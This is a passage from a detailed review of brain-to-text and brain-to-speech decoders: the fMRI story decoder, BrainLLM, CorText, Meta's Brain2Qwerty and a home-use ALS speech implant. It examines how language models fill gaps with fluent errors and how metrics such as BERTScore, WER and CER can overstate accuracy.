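The reanalysts therefore removed the CLIP features, the sampling step or both, and compared all four versions, including the original, using independent measures. No version was consistently best. The sampling step changed the images by an average of only 4.89 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

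Koide-Majima and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply. In their FAQ, which does not mention the reanalysis, they defend some of the disputed choices. They say that the fair way to compare the methods is to give each its own similarity measure, and that they reproduced iCNN with its official code. They left out human judgments because the results depend on who judges, although they had prepared such a test and the journal's reviewers never asked for it.

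The reanalysis is not neutral either, because Kamitani is again a co-author. Kamitani and Shirakawa noted in July 2026 that it was still under review. Having outside raters judge every reconstruction from all three participants would be a fairer test than either side's figures.

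## Language generated from fMRI scans

Decoders that turn fMRI scans into text rely on a language model, as picture decoders rely on an image generator. Several words go by between one scan and the next, so the model has a lot to fill in. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known system of this kind. Three people each listened to about 16 hours of stories in a scanner. The decoder then produced continuous text from scans of the same people hearing a new story, whose transcript serves as the ground truth.

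### Guessing the words and predicting the scan

The system is built around an encoding model, which predicts how the person's brain would respond to a piece of text, the reverse of what most decoders do. GPT-1, an early language model, first converts the text into numbers that represent its meaning. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, then uses those numbers to predict the response at each of 10,000 voxels, allowing for the delay in blood flow.

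Decoding is a loop:

1. A separate model estimates from the scan when the person heard each word.
2. The language model proposes likely next words for every partial text that is still in the running.
3. The encoding model predicts the brain's response to each extended text.
4. The software keeps the texts whose predictions best match the real scan, drops the others and returns to step 1.

It measures the match with

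log p(r | s) = −½ (r − r̂(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − r̂(s)) + constant

where r is the recorded response, r̂(s) is the predicted response to text s, and Σ describes the noise, including noise that voxels share. Suppose there are only two voxels, with independent noise of variance 1, and they respond at 0.8 and 0.4. One candidate predicts 1.0 and 0.2, and another predicts 0.3 and 0.9. Their scores are −0.04 and −0.25, so the scan favours the first by only 1.2 to 1. Evidence this weak has to build up over thousands of voxels and several scans.

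In the speech implants, a weight λ sets how much the language model influences the output. In the fMRI decoder, the language model's influence comes mostly from the shortlist in step 2, because the software compares a word with the scan only if the language model has proposed it. *The Capacity of Thought*, which rebuilt the system, reports that the decoder's vocabulary is 4,668 words and excludes most names.

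### Removing the scan and erasing the context

Tang and colleagues replaced the encoding model's scores with random ones to find out how much the language model could do alone. The rest of the loop stayed the same, so the control still produced fluent text with words at about the right times. About 19% of its words matched the story by BLEU-1, compared with 23% to 25% for the real decoder. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the control scored 0.79 and the decoder 0.81. The gap is small but consistent, with 72% to 82% of time points, depending on the participant, scoring higher than chance.

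For comparison, they also had the story translated into Chinese and back into English, and this version scored about 0.88. Using the scans therefore raised the text's score roughly a fifth to a quarter of the way from the score without brain data to that of a competent translation.

The language model might also have started on the right subject by luck and continued from there. Tang and colleagues tested this by interrupting the decoder at 50-second intervals through the story, for a total of 27 runs. In one version, they erased everything it had written but kept supplying the scans. Performance dropped but soon recovered. In the other, they kept the text but switched to random scores, and performance quickly fell to chance. The decoder therefore needed the scans throughout and could find the subject again without the earlier text.

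They also asked people to read the decoded text and answer questions about the story. They chose four 80-second passages and wrote four multiple-choice questions on each without looking at the decoder's output. Another researcher, who had not seen the output either, wrote the answer options. Readers did better than guessing on nine of the 16 questions.

Participants could also defeat the decoder. *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, an article by Doctrow from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that the decoder could not reproduce a story while the listener was naming and imagining animals or silently telling a different story. Counting by sevens was less effective. People therefore have some control over what a scanner picks up, but only if they know these techniques and can keep up the effort.

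Doctrow adds that a decoder worked only for the person it was trained on, and that training needed that person's cooperation. *The Capacity of Thought* describes a 2025 system from the same laboratory that weakens this protection by aligning brain responses across people, so that decoders transfer better between them.

### The right gist with the wrong facts

The supplement to the paper prints the decoded texts beside the originals. At its best the decoder is impressive. When the storyteller mentions her one-bedroom apartment, the text from participant S2 describes a tiny apartment with a single bedroom. These examples are more typical:

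| Participant and task | Original | Decoded text | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, listening | The narrator has no driving licence | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" | Wrong person |
| S3, listening | The narrator's boyfriend has a very bad temper | "my dad was an alcoholic he was abusive" | Wrong person, invented drinking |
| S1, listening | A jar in the kitchen always has spare money in it | "i didn't have any money or food" | Meaning reversed |
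| S3, imagining a story | The narrator hopes his wife will come back, but she never does | "she was dead when i found her" | Invented death |

Each decoded line is recognizably about the same subject as the original, but would be a serious error in a message or a witness statement. The decoder does worse with names. When the storyteller ends up at Carl's Efficiency Apartments, none of the three decoded texts contains anything like that name. The decoder also often drops numbers, leaving phrases such as "about miles from our house".

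Some of the invented content comes from the data used to fine-tune the language model. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on Reddit comments and autobiographical stories, and the decoded texts are full of first-person accounts of girlfriends, hospitals and the police. One includes "i know this will get buried", a stock phrase Reddit users write when they expect nobody to read their comment.

The participants also watched silent films. In *La Luna*, a boy sees a shooting star crash onto the moon, and the text decoded from participant S2 at that moment describes hearing a crash and seeing a cloud of dust, which is a good match for a film without sound. Two minutes later, the boy climbs a giant star and taps it with a hammer, but the text from S2 describes a woman attacking the narrator with a knife. A reader with only the decoded text could not tell which description to believe.

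The comprehension test can miss such errors. One question is why the narrator needs a ride home, and the options are that she crashed her car, injured her hand, doesn't know how to drive or is too tired. In the text from S3, the narrator is driving someone else, who hasn't learned to drive. A reader would probably still choose the right answer, that she doesn't know how to drive, because no other option fits anything in the text.

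### What similarity scores overlook

BERTScore is meant to give credit for the right meaning in different words. A language model assigns each word an embedding that depends on its context. In the version that measures how much of the original was recovered, each word of the original is paired with the most similar word in the output:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to x_N are the embeddings of the original's words and the yⱼ are those of the output's words.

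Suppose the original is "she never called me back" and the output is "she always called me back". "Never" and "always" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings may well be close. If their cosine is 0.90 and the other four words match at 0.98, the score is 0.96, although the output means the opposite. In a longer passage the error nearly vanishes. If a 50-word passage contains one "not" that the output lacks, and the nearest substitute has a cosine of 0.85, the omission costs at most 0.15/50, or 0.003. A wrong name costs similarly little, because the embedding of one first name is usually close to that of another. (These cosines are invented, but the division by N applies whatever their values.)

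BERTScore is also easy to misread. Any two pieces of ordinary English share many words and constructions, so even text generated without a scan scored 0.79. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports scores of 0.81 to 0.83 for text decoded from fMRI with three sizes of Llama, and cites them as evidence that the text "reliably preserves the semantic content" of the original. These scores may not be directly comparable with those of Tang and colleagues, because BERTScore depends on its settings. But a score in this range means little unless it is compared with a score for text generated without a scan, calculated in the same way.

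### Feeding the scan into the language model

In the loop described above, the language model proposes sentences without receiving the scan. Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *Language Generation from Brain Recordings*, objected that such a system can only choose among the sentences the model proposes. In their alternative, BrainLLM, a small network converts the scan into embeddings of the kind that the language model Llama-2 uses for words. The prompt combines these embeddings with ordinary text, and Llama-2 continues it. Training adjusts only the small network.

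The text in the prompt is the true text that came just before the scan. This resembles teacher forcing in the EEG studies, and it gives the language model a great deal of help that it would not have if someone were composing a message silently. Ye and colleagues therefore compared BrainLLM with two controls. One was Llama-2 with the text prompt alone, and the other was the same system with the brain recordings permuted, so that they no longer belonged to the words being decoded. These are the BLEU-1 scores, in percent. The last column gives the share of BrainLLM's advantage over plain Llama-2 that remained when the recordings were permuted:

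| Dataset | Llama-2 alone | Permuted recordings | Matching recordings | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (5 people) | 24.15 | 32.49 | 33.33 | 91% |
| Huth (8 people) | 15.00 | 16.68 | 18.99 | 42% |
| Narratives (28 people) | 9.53 | 12.69 | 13.75 | 75% |

BrainLLM scored nine points higher than plain Llama-2 on Pereira's dataset, but less than one point of that gain depended on having the right scan. Comparing it only with Llama-2 would therefore have overstated the brain's contribution. Ye and colleagues explain that the system learns the style of the dataset's text during training, and that any brain recording is enough to bring out that style. All of Pereira's texts, for example, read like Wikipedia.

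BrainLLM's advantage over the permuted version is statistically significant on all three datasets and largest on Huth's, which has the most scanning per person. On Huth's dataset, BrainLLM gave the true continuation a higher probability than the permuted version did 76.7% of the time. Human readers saw a smaller difference. In 3,000 comparisons of the two outputs, they judged BrainLLM's closer in meaning to the original 48.4% of the time and the permuted version's 39.2%, and could not decide on the rest.

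The matching scan helped more when Llama-2 had given the true continuation a low probability. This is encouraging, because the language model's prior fails on names and unexpected turns. But the correlation between how improbable the continuation was and how much the scan helped was only 0.08 to 0.15, so improbability accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in the scan's benefit.

BrainLLM's output gets much worse without the text prompt. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which its word error rate without the prompt was 95.41%, against 97.00% for the decoder of Tang and colleagues and 95.03% for a successor from 2026. The share of words decoded exactly has barely changed in three years of work on these decoders.

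### Bigger language models and a return to matching

*The Capacity of Thought* tried to improve the original loop by having the larger GPT-2 propose the words and using 15,000 voxels. On three new stories from one participant, the score on METEOR, a word-matching measure that also accepts synonyms, rose from 0.134 to 0.144. The paper's headline figure of 0.149 comes from picking the better of two configurations for each story after seeing its score. The same team also built a model that fed scans directly into Llama. Its apparent success at picking answers came from the preceding text, and on whole stories its METEOR score was 0.029 with or without the scans.

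*Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (Caris, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2026) describes NOEMA, a decoder that ranks audio segments instead of generating text. It takes seven consecutive scans and ranks about 2,000 segments the person might have been hearing. For three of the people in the English story-listening dataset, it placed the right segment in the top ten 43.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The test recordings came from sessions kept out of training, and no story appeared in both the training and test sets.

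This is much stronger evidence than a BERTScore of 0.81 that the scans contain information, but it is a little less precise than it sounds because neighbouring segments share most of their content. A new segment starts every two seconds, and most of its features cover the preceding ten seconds. Ten neighbouring segments span about 20 seconds, so the task is closer to finding the right 20-second passage among 200.

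Some of the information NOEMA uses also concerns sound. On a second dataset, of French podcasts, its top-ten rate was 27.6% when it matched scans to the meaning of the text alone, and 42.7% when it also used features of the audio and speech. Like the MEG decoders that match recordings to audio clips, NOEMA would therefore probably do worse on imagined speech, and it can't transcribe a new sentence.

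### Answering questions about a scene

*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorText, a system that lets a researcher ask questions about what someone saw. It uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. A small network for each brain region converts that region's activity into input for Llama 3.1, which then receives a question such as "What's in this picture?" The system learns from captions and question-and-answer pairs about the photographs, but never receives the photographs themselves.

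A language model will usually answer a question about a scan whether or not the scan contains the answer. Suppose a scan reveals only that the person was looking at a picture of surfing, and someone asks how many people are in the picture. If 70% of surfing photographs show one person, a system that always answers "one" will be right 70% of the time without decoding any number from the scan.

Bosch and colleagues compared CorText with a copy trained on shuffled brain data. For participant 1, the most common caption score was 0.81 for CorText and 0.46 for the copy. People's captions of the same photograph averaged 0.87 on this measure, so Bosch and colleagues describe CorText's result as about 93% of human consistency. But this compares CorText's most common score, which a tail of bad captions would not affect, with a human average. CorText also beat the copy on detailed questions, including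 those about the number of objects.

These controls establish that the scans contributed, but not how much detail came from them. The shuffled copy tended to give roughly the same caption for every photograph, so a decoder that recognized only the type of scene would easily outperform it. Such a decoder would also outperform it at counting if some types of scene usually contain more objects than others. CorText's typical mistakes, such as taking surfers for skateboarders or skiers, suggest that it often identifies the general type of scene and little more.

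To test whether CorText was just sorting scans into categories from its training data, Bosch and colleagues trained versions on participant 1's data with all the zebras, surfers or airplanes removed. When given a scan from someone looking at a zebra, the version trained without zebras described a horse or a giraffe, often with a plausible background such as savanna. The animal's general shape probably came from the scan. The savanna may have come from the scan or from the language model's learned association between giraffes and savanna, and the caption alone isn't enough to tell which.

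They then asked these versions to choose between "zebra", "surfer" and "airplane". The versions never trained on zebras or surfers were right whenever they gave a valid answer, and the version never trained on airplanes got 58.3%, against 33.3% for guessing. But the question supplied the missing word, so a system that has decoded only "something like a horse" will choose "zebra" from that list. Offering "horse" as well would make the test more informative.

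In another experiment, Bosch and colleagues altered the recorded data before giving it to CorText. In scans from people viewing scenes with nobody in them, they raised the activity of the 1% of measurement points that respond most strongly to faces. CorText's captions began to mention people, and did so more often as the change grew. Lowering the same activity in scans from people viewing scenes that did include people removed those people from the captions. This is good evidence that CorText uses the brain data sensibly, but it also means that a disturbance in a small part of the scan can add a person to an otherwise accurate description.

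A further control would help separate the scan's contribution from the language model's. An experimenter could give Llama only the caption that CorText produced and ask it the same detailed questions. If Llama answered them as well as CorText did, the extra detail in CorText's answers would be guesswork based on the caption.

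## Typed sentences decoded from MEG, with and without a large language model

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes MEG recordings of people typing, so researchers can check its output letter by letter against the logged keystrokes. Published error rates for its second version cover the output before and after the language model is applied, so researchers can also measure how much the model corrects and how much it makes up.

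### Typing a sentence without seeing it

In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Levy, Zhang and colleagues described the first version. They recorded 35 volunteers with EEG or MEG as they typed sentences they had just read on a screen. The decoder received a half-second window of signal for each keystroke, and a model of nine-letter sequences then revised its guesses. On average, it got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG, though the MEG error rate was 19% for the best participants. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the version later published in *Nature Neuroscience* lowered the average MEG error rate to 29%.

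*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, released in June 2026. Nine volunteers spent ten hours each in the MEG scanner and together typed 22,000 sentences. They heard a sentence, paused briefly and then typed it without seeing what they typed, according to *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* in The Decoder. Hiding the text kept them from noticing and fixing their mistakes, and kept the brain's response to letters on a screen out of the recording.

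The first version needed the exact time of every keystroke, which someone who can't press keys couldn't provide. The second takes a continuous stretch of signal and locates the characters without those times. The Decoder reports that this harder task was possible only because the new dataset has ten times more recordings per person and far more varied sentences.

### Characters, words and sentences

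*Text Without Typing* explains the three stages. In the first, an encoder network trained on whole typed sentences turns the signal into a string of characters and an embedding for each character.

The second stage, the aligner, averages the character embeddings within each word. Training pushes each average towards the embedding that the language model Qwen3 uses for the true word. The aligner separates words at the spaces the encoder predicted, so if the encoder misses a space, two words get a single embedding.

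Finally, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 writes the sentence from the characters and word embeddings. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce the correct sentence from this imperfect input. Because it writes the sentence instead of just rescoring candidates, it can add words for which the encoder found no evidence.

### Fewer wrong words, more wrong letters

The Decoder gives the average error rates for the encoder alone and for two ways of correcting its output. The n-gram model, taken from the first version, relies only on which letters tend to follow one another.

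| Output | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder with n-gram model | 26% | 43% |
| Full system with Qwen3 | 31% | 39% |

The letter-based n-gram model reduced both word and character errors, lowering the encoder's word error rate by 12 percentage points. Using Qwen3 instead lowered the word error rate by 16 points, but its character error rate was five points higher than the n-gram model's and also higher than that of the encoder alone.

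In one example from the worst-performing participant, the full system decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs". The output is good English and has the right number of words, but it shares only the word "not" with the original. Six of the seven words are wrong, so the WER is 86%. Turning one sentence into the other takes 18 character edits, and the original has 33 characters, so the CER is 55%.

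Suppose a decoder had instead produced "cats ate noy allpwed on thjs rosd", in which each wrong letter is next to the right one on the keyboard. Six of the seven words are wrong, so the WER is again 86%, but the CER is only 6/33, or 18%. Most people could work out the intended sentence from this output, but nobody could work it out from the sentence about the stairs.

WER scores these two failures equally because it counts any wrong word as one error, whether one letter is wrong or the whole word is. A language model can therefore lower WER a lot by fixing words that are one letter off, while replacing a badly garbled word with a fluent wrong one adds almost nothing to it. With CER, by contrast, fixing a nearly correct word removes only one character error, and replacing a garbled word may discard several letters that the encoder had right.

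Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoder handles two sentences of equal length, each typed by a different user. In the first, the signal is clear, and the encoder gets 40% of words and 10% of characters wrong. The language model reduces these errors to 5% and 2%. In the second, the signal is weak, and the encoder gets 90% of words and 50% of characters wrong. The language model produces a different sentence, with 90% of words and 65% of characters wrong. The average word error rate falls from 65% to 47.5%, while the average character error rate rises from 30% to 33.5%. The second user's output is less accurate than before, but the average word error rate shows only an improvement.

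The encoder's scores suggest that its errors were bunched in this way. If each character had an independent 28% chance of being wrong, a four-letter word would be correct only 27% of the time (0.72⁴), and the WER would be around 70% or higher. The actual WER was 55%, so decoding must have been fairly accurate for some words, sentences or participants and very poor for others. A language model would therefore have many errors to correct, but also many gaps it could fill with invented text.

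The Decoder says that the n-gram model stays closer to the letters but "rarely produces a real word". That can't be true in general, because with a WER of 43%, more than half its words must have been correct. The claim may be true of the worst sentences.

Zhang and colleagues regard the improvement in words and meaning as more important than the loss in characters, because communication depends on meaning. The full system also did better on the semantic error rate, which measures how far the output's meaning is from the original's. Their argument is convincing for a sentence that is mostly right, but weaker for one like the sentence about the stairs, because a listener may act on a plausible sentence instead of asking again, as they would after hearing nonsense. Showing the encoder's letters below the finished sentence would let the user see when the two had little in common.

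The choice of measure also affects how a system develops. Zhang and colleagues had three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite code and run experiments to lower the error rate. Their improvements included shorter prompts and randomly withholding one type of input during training. Engineers picked the final settings by hand, according to Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026). Any search that aims only to lower WER will favour fluent guesses, because a wrong word raises WER by the same amount however far it is from the correct one.

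### How the headline figures compare

The best participant's word error rate was 22%. The Decoder reports that 28% of this person's sentences were decoded perfectly and 47% had at most one wrong word. The paper's abstract rounds the 47% up to "half of the sentences", and Meta's announcement gives it as "more than half".

Meta also compares the system's 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% evidently comes from an fMRI study that The Decoder cites, in which word error rates were 92% to 94%. Much of the difference comes from the task, since fMRI decoders aim to recover the gist, whereas Brain2Qwerty's participants pressed a key for every letter.

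Implants that decode attempted typing or handwriting movements are a closer comparison, and they are much more accurate. The Decoder reports a WER below 2% for invasive typing interfaces. It also reports that Brain2Qwerty cannot yet run in real time, although Meta describes the pipeline as "capable of real-time sentence decoding".

### Correcting the user's typing

People make typing mistakes, especially when they can't see the text. InfoQ (2026) reports that the second version can correct some of them. In those cases, the volunteer heard one thing and typed another, so the correct output depends on whether it is checked against the sentence they heard or the keys they pressed. If someone meant to type "road" but typed "roaf", an output of "road" is faithful to what they meant but not to what they typed.

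The correction may come from Qwen3, which could replace "roaf" because it isn't a word, as any spelling checker would, or from the brain signal, which may contain traces of the intended letter even though the finger hit another one. Levy and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in the first version. Its errors suggested that it relied mainly on brain activity that controls movement, but their analysis of typing mistakes suggested that higher-level processes also contributed.

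The difference matters when a user wants to write something unusual, such as a rare surname. A correction based on the brain signal would keep the surname if the person meant to type it, while one based on spelling would tend to replace it with a more common word. Comparing the encoder's letters with both records, before any language model is applied, would show how often the signal indicated the intended letter.

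### Replacing the recording with a synthetic signal

The sentence about the stairs might make a reader wonder whether the system uses brain activity at all. Jayalath and Parker Jones, whose synthetic signals exposed the timing shortcut in word decoding, ran the same kind of test on the first version of Brain2Qwerty. Its windows were aligned to keystrokes, so the network could in principle have inferred the typing rhythm from them. Some letters follow each other faster than others, so the network might have used the rhythm to guess the letters.

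The synthetic signal kept the alignment of the windows but contained no brain activity. Balanced accuracy for characters on test data was 34.9% with real MEG and 6.8% with the synthetic signal, where chance is 3.45%. Timing could therefore account for only about a tenth of the accuracy above chance, and the rest depended on something in the recording.

This result may not apply to the second version, which has a new encoder and a much stronger language model. That version doesn't use aligned windows, so it can't learn keystroke timing from them. But the recording still shows how long the person spent typing, and Qwen3 has learned what the dataset's sentences typically look like. Giving the full system a recording of the same person typing a different sentence of similar length would show how much of its 61% word accuracy it could reach without the right signal.

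The synthetic signal also removes everything else that the sensors pick up, including any magnetic disturbance from moving hands. The Decoder reports that the useful activity came mainly from the motor cortex, so the system is unlikely to have relied only on that disturbance. However, some of the motor cortex activity may depend on moving the fingers and feeling the keys. All the volunteers were healthy, so the results don't show how well the system would work for someone who can only attempt to type.

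### What more recordings would change

A more accurate encoder leaves less for a language model to infer. *Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder got roughly half the characters wrong with 20 hours of training data and roughly a quarter wrong with all 90 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The error rate fell by about 11 or 12 percentage points each time the data doubled. If that trend held for one more doubling, to 180 hours, the rate would be around 14%. The trend can't hold indefinitely, since the error rate would eventually fall below zero.

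In a post quoted by InfoQ, Tory Green, co-founder of the computing company io.net, attributed the improvement over the first version almost entirely to the extra data. The scores partly support this, since the old n-gram method reached 43% on the new recordings and Qwen3 only lowered that to 39%. But the new encoder also wasn't given keystroke times, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

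Much of the benefit came from pooling the volunteers' data. In one comparison, the median participant's WER was 66.5% when the system trained on that person alone and 47.8% with the combined method. That median is hard to reconcile with the main result's average of 39%, so this comparison may have used a different setup. Because pooling helped, a new user might need less than ten hours of recording, but an encoder trained mostly on other people could also carry over those people's habits.

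### Synthesizing speech with and without words

The same choice arises when an implant produces speech. In *Brain2Speech-Net*, Chandra, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to turn brain activity into sound, using intracortical recordings published by Willett and colleagues. Because the participant could not speak intelligibly, Chandra and colleagues trained on artificial targets, which they made by having text-to-speech software read the prompted sentences aloud.

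All the systems used the same design for the first network, which turns the recording into evidence for phonemes. Two of the systems then decoded text with a 125,000-word n-gram model and had a synthetic voice read it out. One of those two also used a large language model to rerank the 100 best sentences.

Brain2Speech-Net itself skips the text. It estimates how many phonemes the sentence has, assigns a stretch of the recording to each one, and passes the result to the part of a text-to-speech model that generates sound. Chandra and colleagues call this a phoneme bottleneck. The last system predicted short units of sound directly. A speech-recognition program, Whisper, transcribed every system's output, with these results on sentences kept out of training:

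| Route from brain to speech | Word error rate | Computing time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Text, n-gram model | 22.9% | over 1.8 s |
| Text, n-gram model and large language model | 20.6% | over 1.8 s |
| Phoneme bottleneck | 47.2% | 0.53 s |
| Direct sound units | 105.4% | 0.06 s |

As with Brain2Qwerty, the simpler language model came close to the best score, and the large one lowered the error rate by only another 2.3 points. Decoding without words more than doubled the error rate but made the system fast enough for conversation. Outputs also no longer had to come from a word list, so a badly decoded word may come out as a strange noise instead of a different word.

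The results on training sentences help explain the difference. Brain2Speech-Net's error rate on them was only 6.8%, close to the 5.9% of the text route with the n-gram model. The network could represent the link between brain activity and speech, but it had too little data to apply it to new sentences, and the word-based systems made up for this with knowledge of English. The direct sound units failed even on the training sentences, with an error rate of 101.1%. But Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier system of this type that had an error rate of about 25% with a 1,024-word vocabulary and electrodes on the surface of the brain.

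These figures are harder to interpret because Whisper has itself learned which words are likely. It transcribed the artificial target speech with an error rate of only 2.5%, but it may turn an unclear sound into a plausible word. Using Whisper to score Brain2Speech-Net's output could therefore reintroduce some of the guessing that Brain2Speech-Net avoids.

*High-fidelity neural speech reconstruction through an efficient acoustic-linguistic dual-pathway framework* (Li, Guo and colleagues) found an even larger gap for speech that people heard. The researchers recorded from the brain surface of nine patients listening to English sentences, using only 20 minutes of data per patient. A pathway that reconstructed the sound alone got 28.1% of phonemes and 74.6% of words wrong. Adding a pathway that predicted words and read them out with a speech generator reduced these error rates to 12.0% and 18.9%.

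They also replaced the first half, the second half or all of the brain recording with noise. The sound pathway's output got worse where the noise was, which is good evidence that the pathway followed the recording moment by moment. The word pathway needs its own version of this test, because a speech generator reads out wrong words as clearly as right ones.

Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) synthesized a voice directly from attempted speech without a language model. Chandra and colleagues note that this work showed that intracortical recordings also carry information about prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. A system that first converts speech to text discards this information, so the stress on each word comes from the speech synthesizer rather than the user. The voice can therefore misrepresent its user even when every word is right. For example, "She didn't take it" can be a plain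 statement or an accusation against someone else, depending on the stress.

A direct voice produces no text to compare with the prompt, so its accuracy depends on what people hear. The most informative test is to have listeners who don't know the sentence write down what they hear. Ratings are easier to collect but measure something other than accuracy. Twenty listeners gave Brain2Speech-Net's speech an average of 3.34 out of 5 for intelligibility, although the speech recognizer Whisper got nearly half the words wrong. In Li and colleagues' study, listeners rated the word pathway's speech higher than the original recordings because the speech generator had learned from cleaner audio.

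## A speech implant used at home and rated by its user

T15, whose implant was the opening example of how a decoder produces text, is Casey Harrell. He has allowed the researchers to publish his name. Surgeons implanted the 256 electrodes in July 2023. He could still make sounds, but because of ALS, strangers could not understand him. He could communicate about seven words a minute through an assistant who knew his speech well, and about six by typing with a head-controlled mouse.

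Harrell has used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, mostly with no researcher present. Unlike most of the volunteers in the EEG, MEG and fMRI experiments, he composes his own sentences, so the evidence about the implant's accuracy at home comes from his ratings.

### Checking conversations in the first months

*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) covers the first eight months. On the first day, after half an hour of training data, the decoder got 0.44% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, it got 9.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. With more data, the error rate fell to about 2.5%. All three error rates come from copy tasks.

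Because Harrell can still make sounds, the electrodes might have picked up vibrations from his voice. The researchers looked for signs of this in the recordings and found none. He has since switched to silent speech, moving his face without using his voice, and the decoder still works well.

The researchers also tried to measure accuracy in conversation. Of 1,189 sentences that Harrell composed himself in the early sessions, they established the intended wording of 925 by asking him, considering the context and examining the decoder's phoneme probabilities. The word error rate on those sentences was 3.7%. The researchers warn that leaving out the other sentences may have distorted this figure. A badly garbled sentence, for example, is harder to reconstruct. The phoneme probabilities also come from the decoder being tested, so they are not independent evidence of what he meant.

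In one session, the researchers checked all 43 sentences with Harrell and found an error rate of 2.5%, the same as in copy tasks. This is the most direct evidence that the decoder can be as accurate in free conversation as with prompts. But the session contained only 873 words, about 16 minutes of speech at his current speed.

### Choosing and correcting a sentence

As described earlier, the current system decodes phonemes, turns them into candidate sentences, and rescores those with a large language model. Harrell sees words appear as he speaks, but they may change after he stops, when the software reprocesses the whole recording. The reprocessing usually takes less than two seconds.

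Since day 361 after the operation, the large language model has also received Harrell's recently decoded sentences, so that it can choose the candidate that best fits the conversation. In the earlier invented example, the language model's odds of 20 to 1 for "rain" outweighed the brain signal's 3 to 1 for "wren". After several sentences about birds, the language model's odds for "rain" might fall to 2 to 1, and the decoder would correctly choose "wren". But if one of those sentences had been wrongly decoded as a remark about the weather and Harrell had not corrected it, the odds for "rain" might rise instead, making another error more likely.

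Harrell can correct a sentence before using it, usually by looking at buttons on the screen. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes how he and the researchers developed the correction menus together. At first, he had to repeat the whole sentence if any word was wrong. A menu added on day 227 let him choose from the five highest-scoring candidates. Since day 462, he has also been able to select a single word and replace it with a suggestion from ModernBERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the text around it.

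These menus can miss the same words as the decoder. The search and the language models have already ranked the five sentences, and ModernBERT bases its suggestions on the surrounding text rather than the brain recording. Both menus may therefore omit an unusual word that Harrell wants. He can then type it on an on-screen keyboard or use a spelling mode, in which he attempts to say individual letters. After typing a replacement, he marked 76% of the sentences as fully correct, compared with 65% after using other editing options, such as adding or deleting words.

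Accurate corrections take time. Across three versions of the correction screen, the average time the user spent on a sentence rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds, while the share of sentences that ended up fully correct went from 40% to 41% to 59%. Sentences that he successfully corrected word by word averaged 18 words and took 46 seconds to correct, whereas saying 18 words at his usual speed would take about 19 seconds. Peracha and colleagues note that a sentence often doesn't need to be fully correct in conversation, but that he may want it to be in a report or a written message.

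### What the 99%, 92% and 79% measure

In the 2026 study, Card and colleagues report 99.2% word accuracy in copy tasks. For home use, they report how Harrell rated 183,060 sentences. His options were "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" and "incorrect", although the published totals combine them differently:

| Result at home | Share | Approximate number of sentences | Included in the 79% | Included in the 92% |
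|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% | 97,600 | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected by Harrell | 12.9% | 23,600 | No | Yes |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% | 47,800 | Yes | Yes |
| Incorrect | 7.7% | 14,100 | No | No |

The "mostly correct" row presumably includes the sentences with one word wrong, which have no row of their own.

Card and colleagues add the first three rows to report that Harrell labelled 92% of sentences as decoded at least mostly correctly. *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), an article from the US National Institutes of Health, gives 79% because it counts the corrected sentences separately. The 92% is a reasonable measure of how often he ended up with a usable sentence, but it includes sentences he corrected himself. He changed only about one word in eight in those sentences, so most of them would probably have counted as mostly correct anyway. The decoder produced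 exactly what he meant, without his help, 53.3% of the time.

News reports sometimes apply the copy-task figure to home use, which the study doesn't support. For example, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the result as "99% accurate speech over two years of independent daily use".

The gap between 99.2% and 53.3% is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is for words and the second is for whole sentences. Harrell's sentences at home averaged 10.7 words. If each word had an independent 99.2% chance of being right, a sentence of that length would be fully correct 92% of the time (0.992^10.7).

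Another part of the gap comes from how he speaks. The 99% result is for vocalized speech, at about 31 words a minute. Harrell found silent speech less tiring and gradually adopted it at home, where he averages 56 words a minute. Silent speech in copy tasks had a word accuracy of 96.5% at about 50 words a minute. At that accuracy, a sentence of average length would be fully correct about 68% of the time.

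The difference between 68% and 53.3% still needs an explanation. It may be larger than this calculation suggests, because real errors tend to cluster in a few sentences, which leaves more sentences fully correct. Home use includes long days, tiredness and subjects that no prompt covered. The ratings also span 19 months, during which the researchers replaced the decoder with a better one and fixed a serious bug.

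The ratings allow only a rough estimate of the word error rate in home use. Harrell thinks most of his longer "mostly correct" sentences have 85% to 95% of their words right. In the incorrect sentences, anywhere from a third to all of the words could be wrong. If sentences in every group were equally long, the overall error rate would be between about 5% and 13%. The error rate in copy tasks was 0.8% with vocalized speech and 3.5% with silent speech.

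### Fluent errors that count as mostly correct

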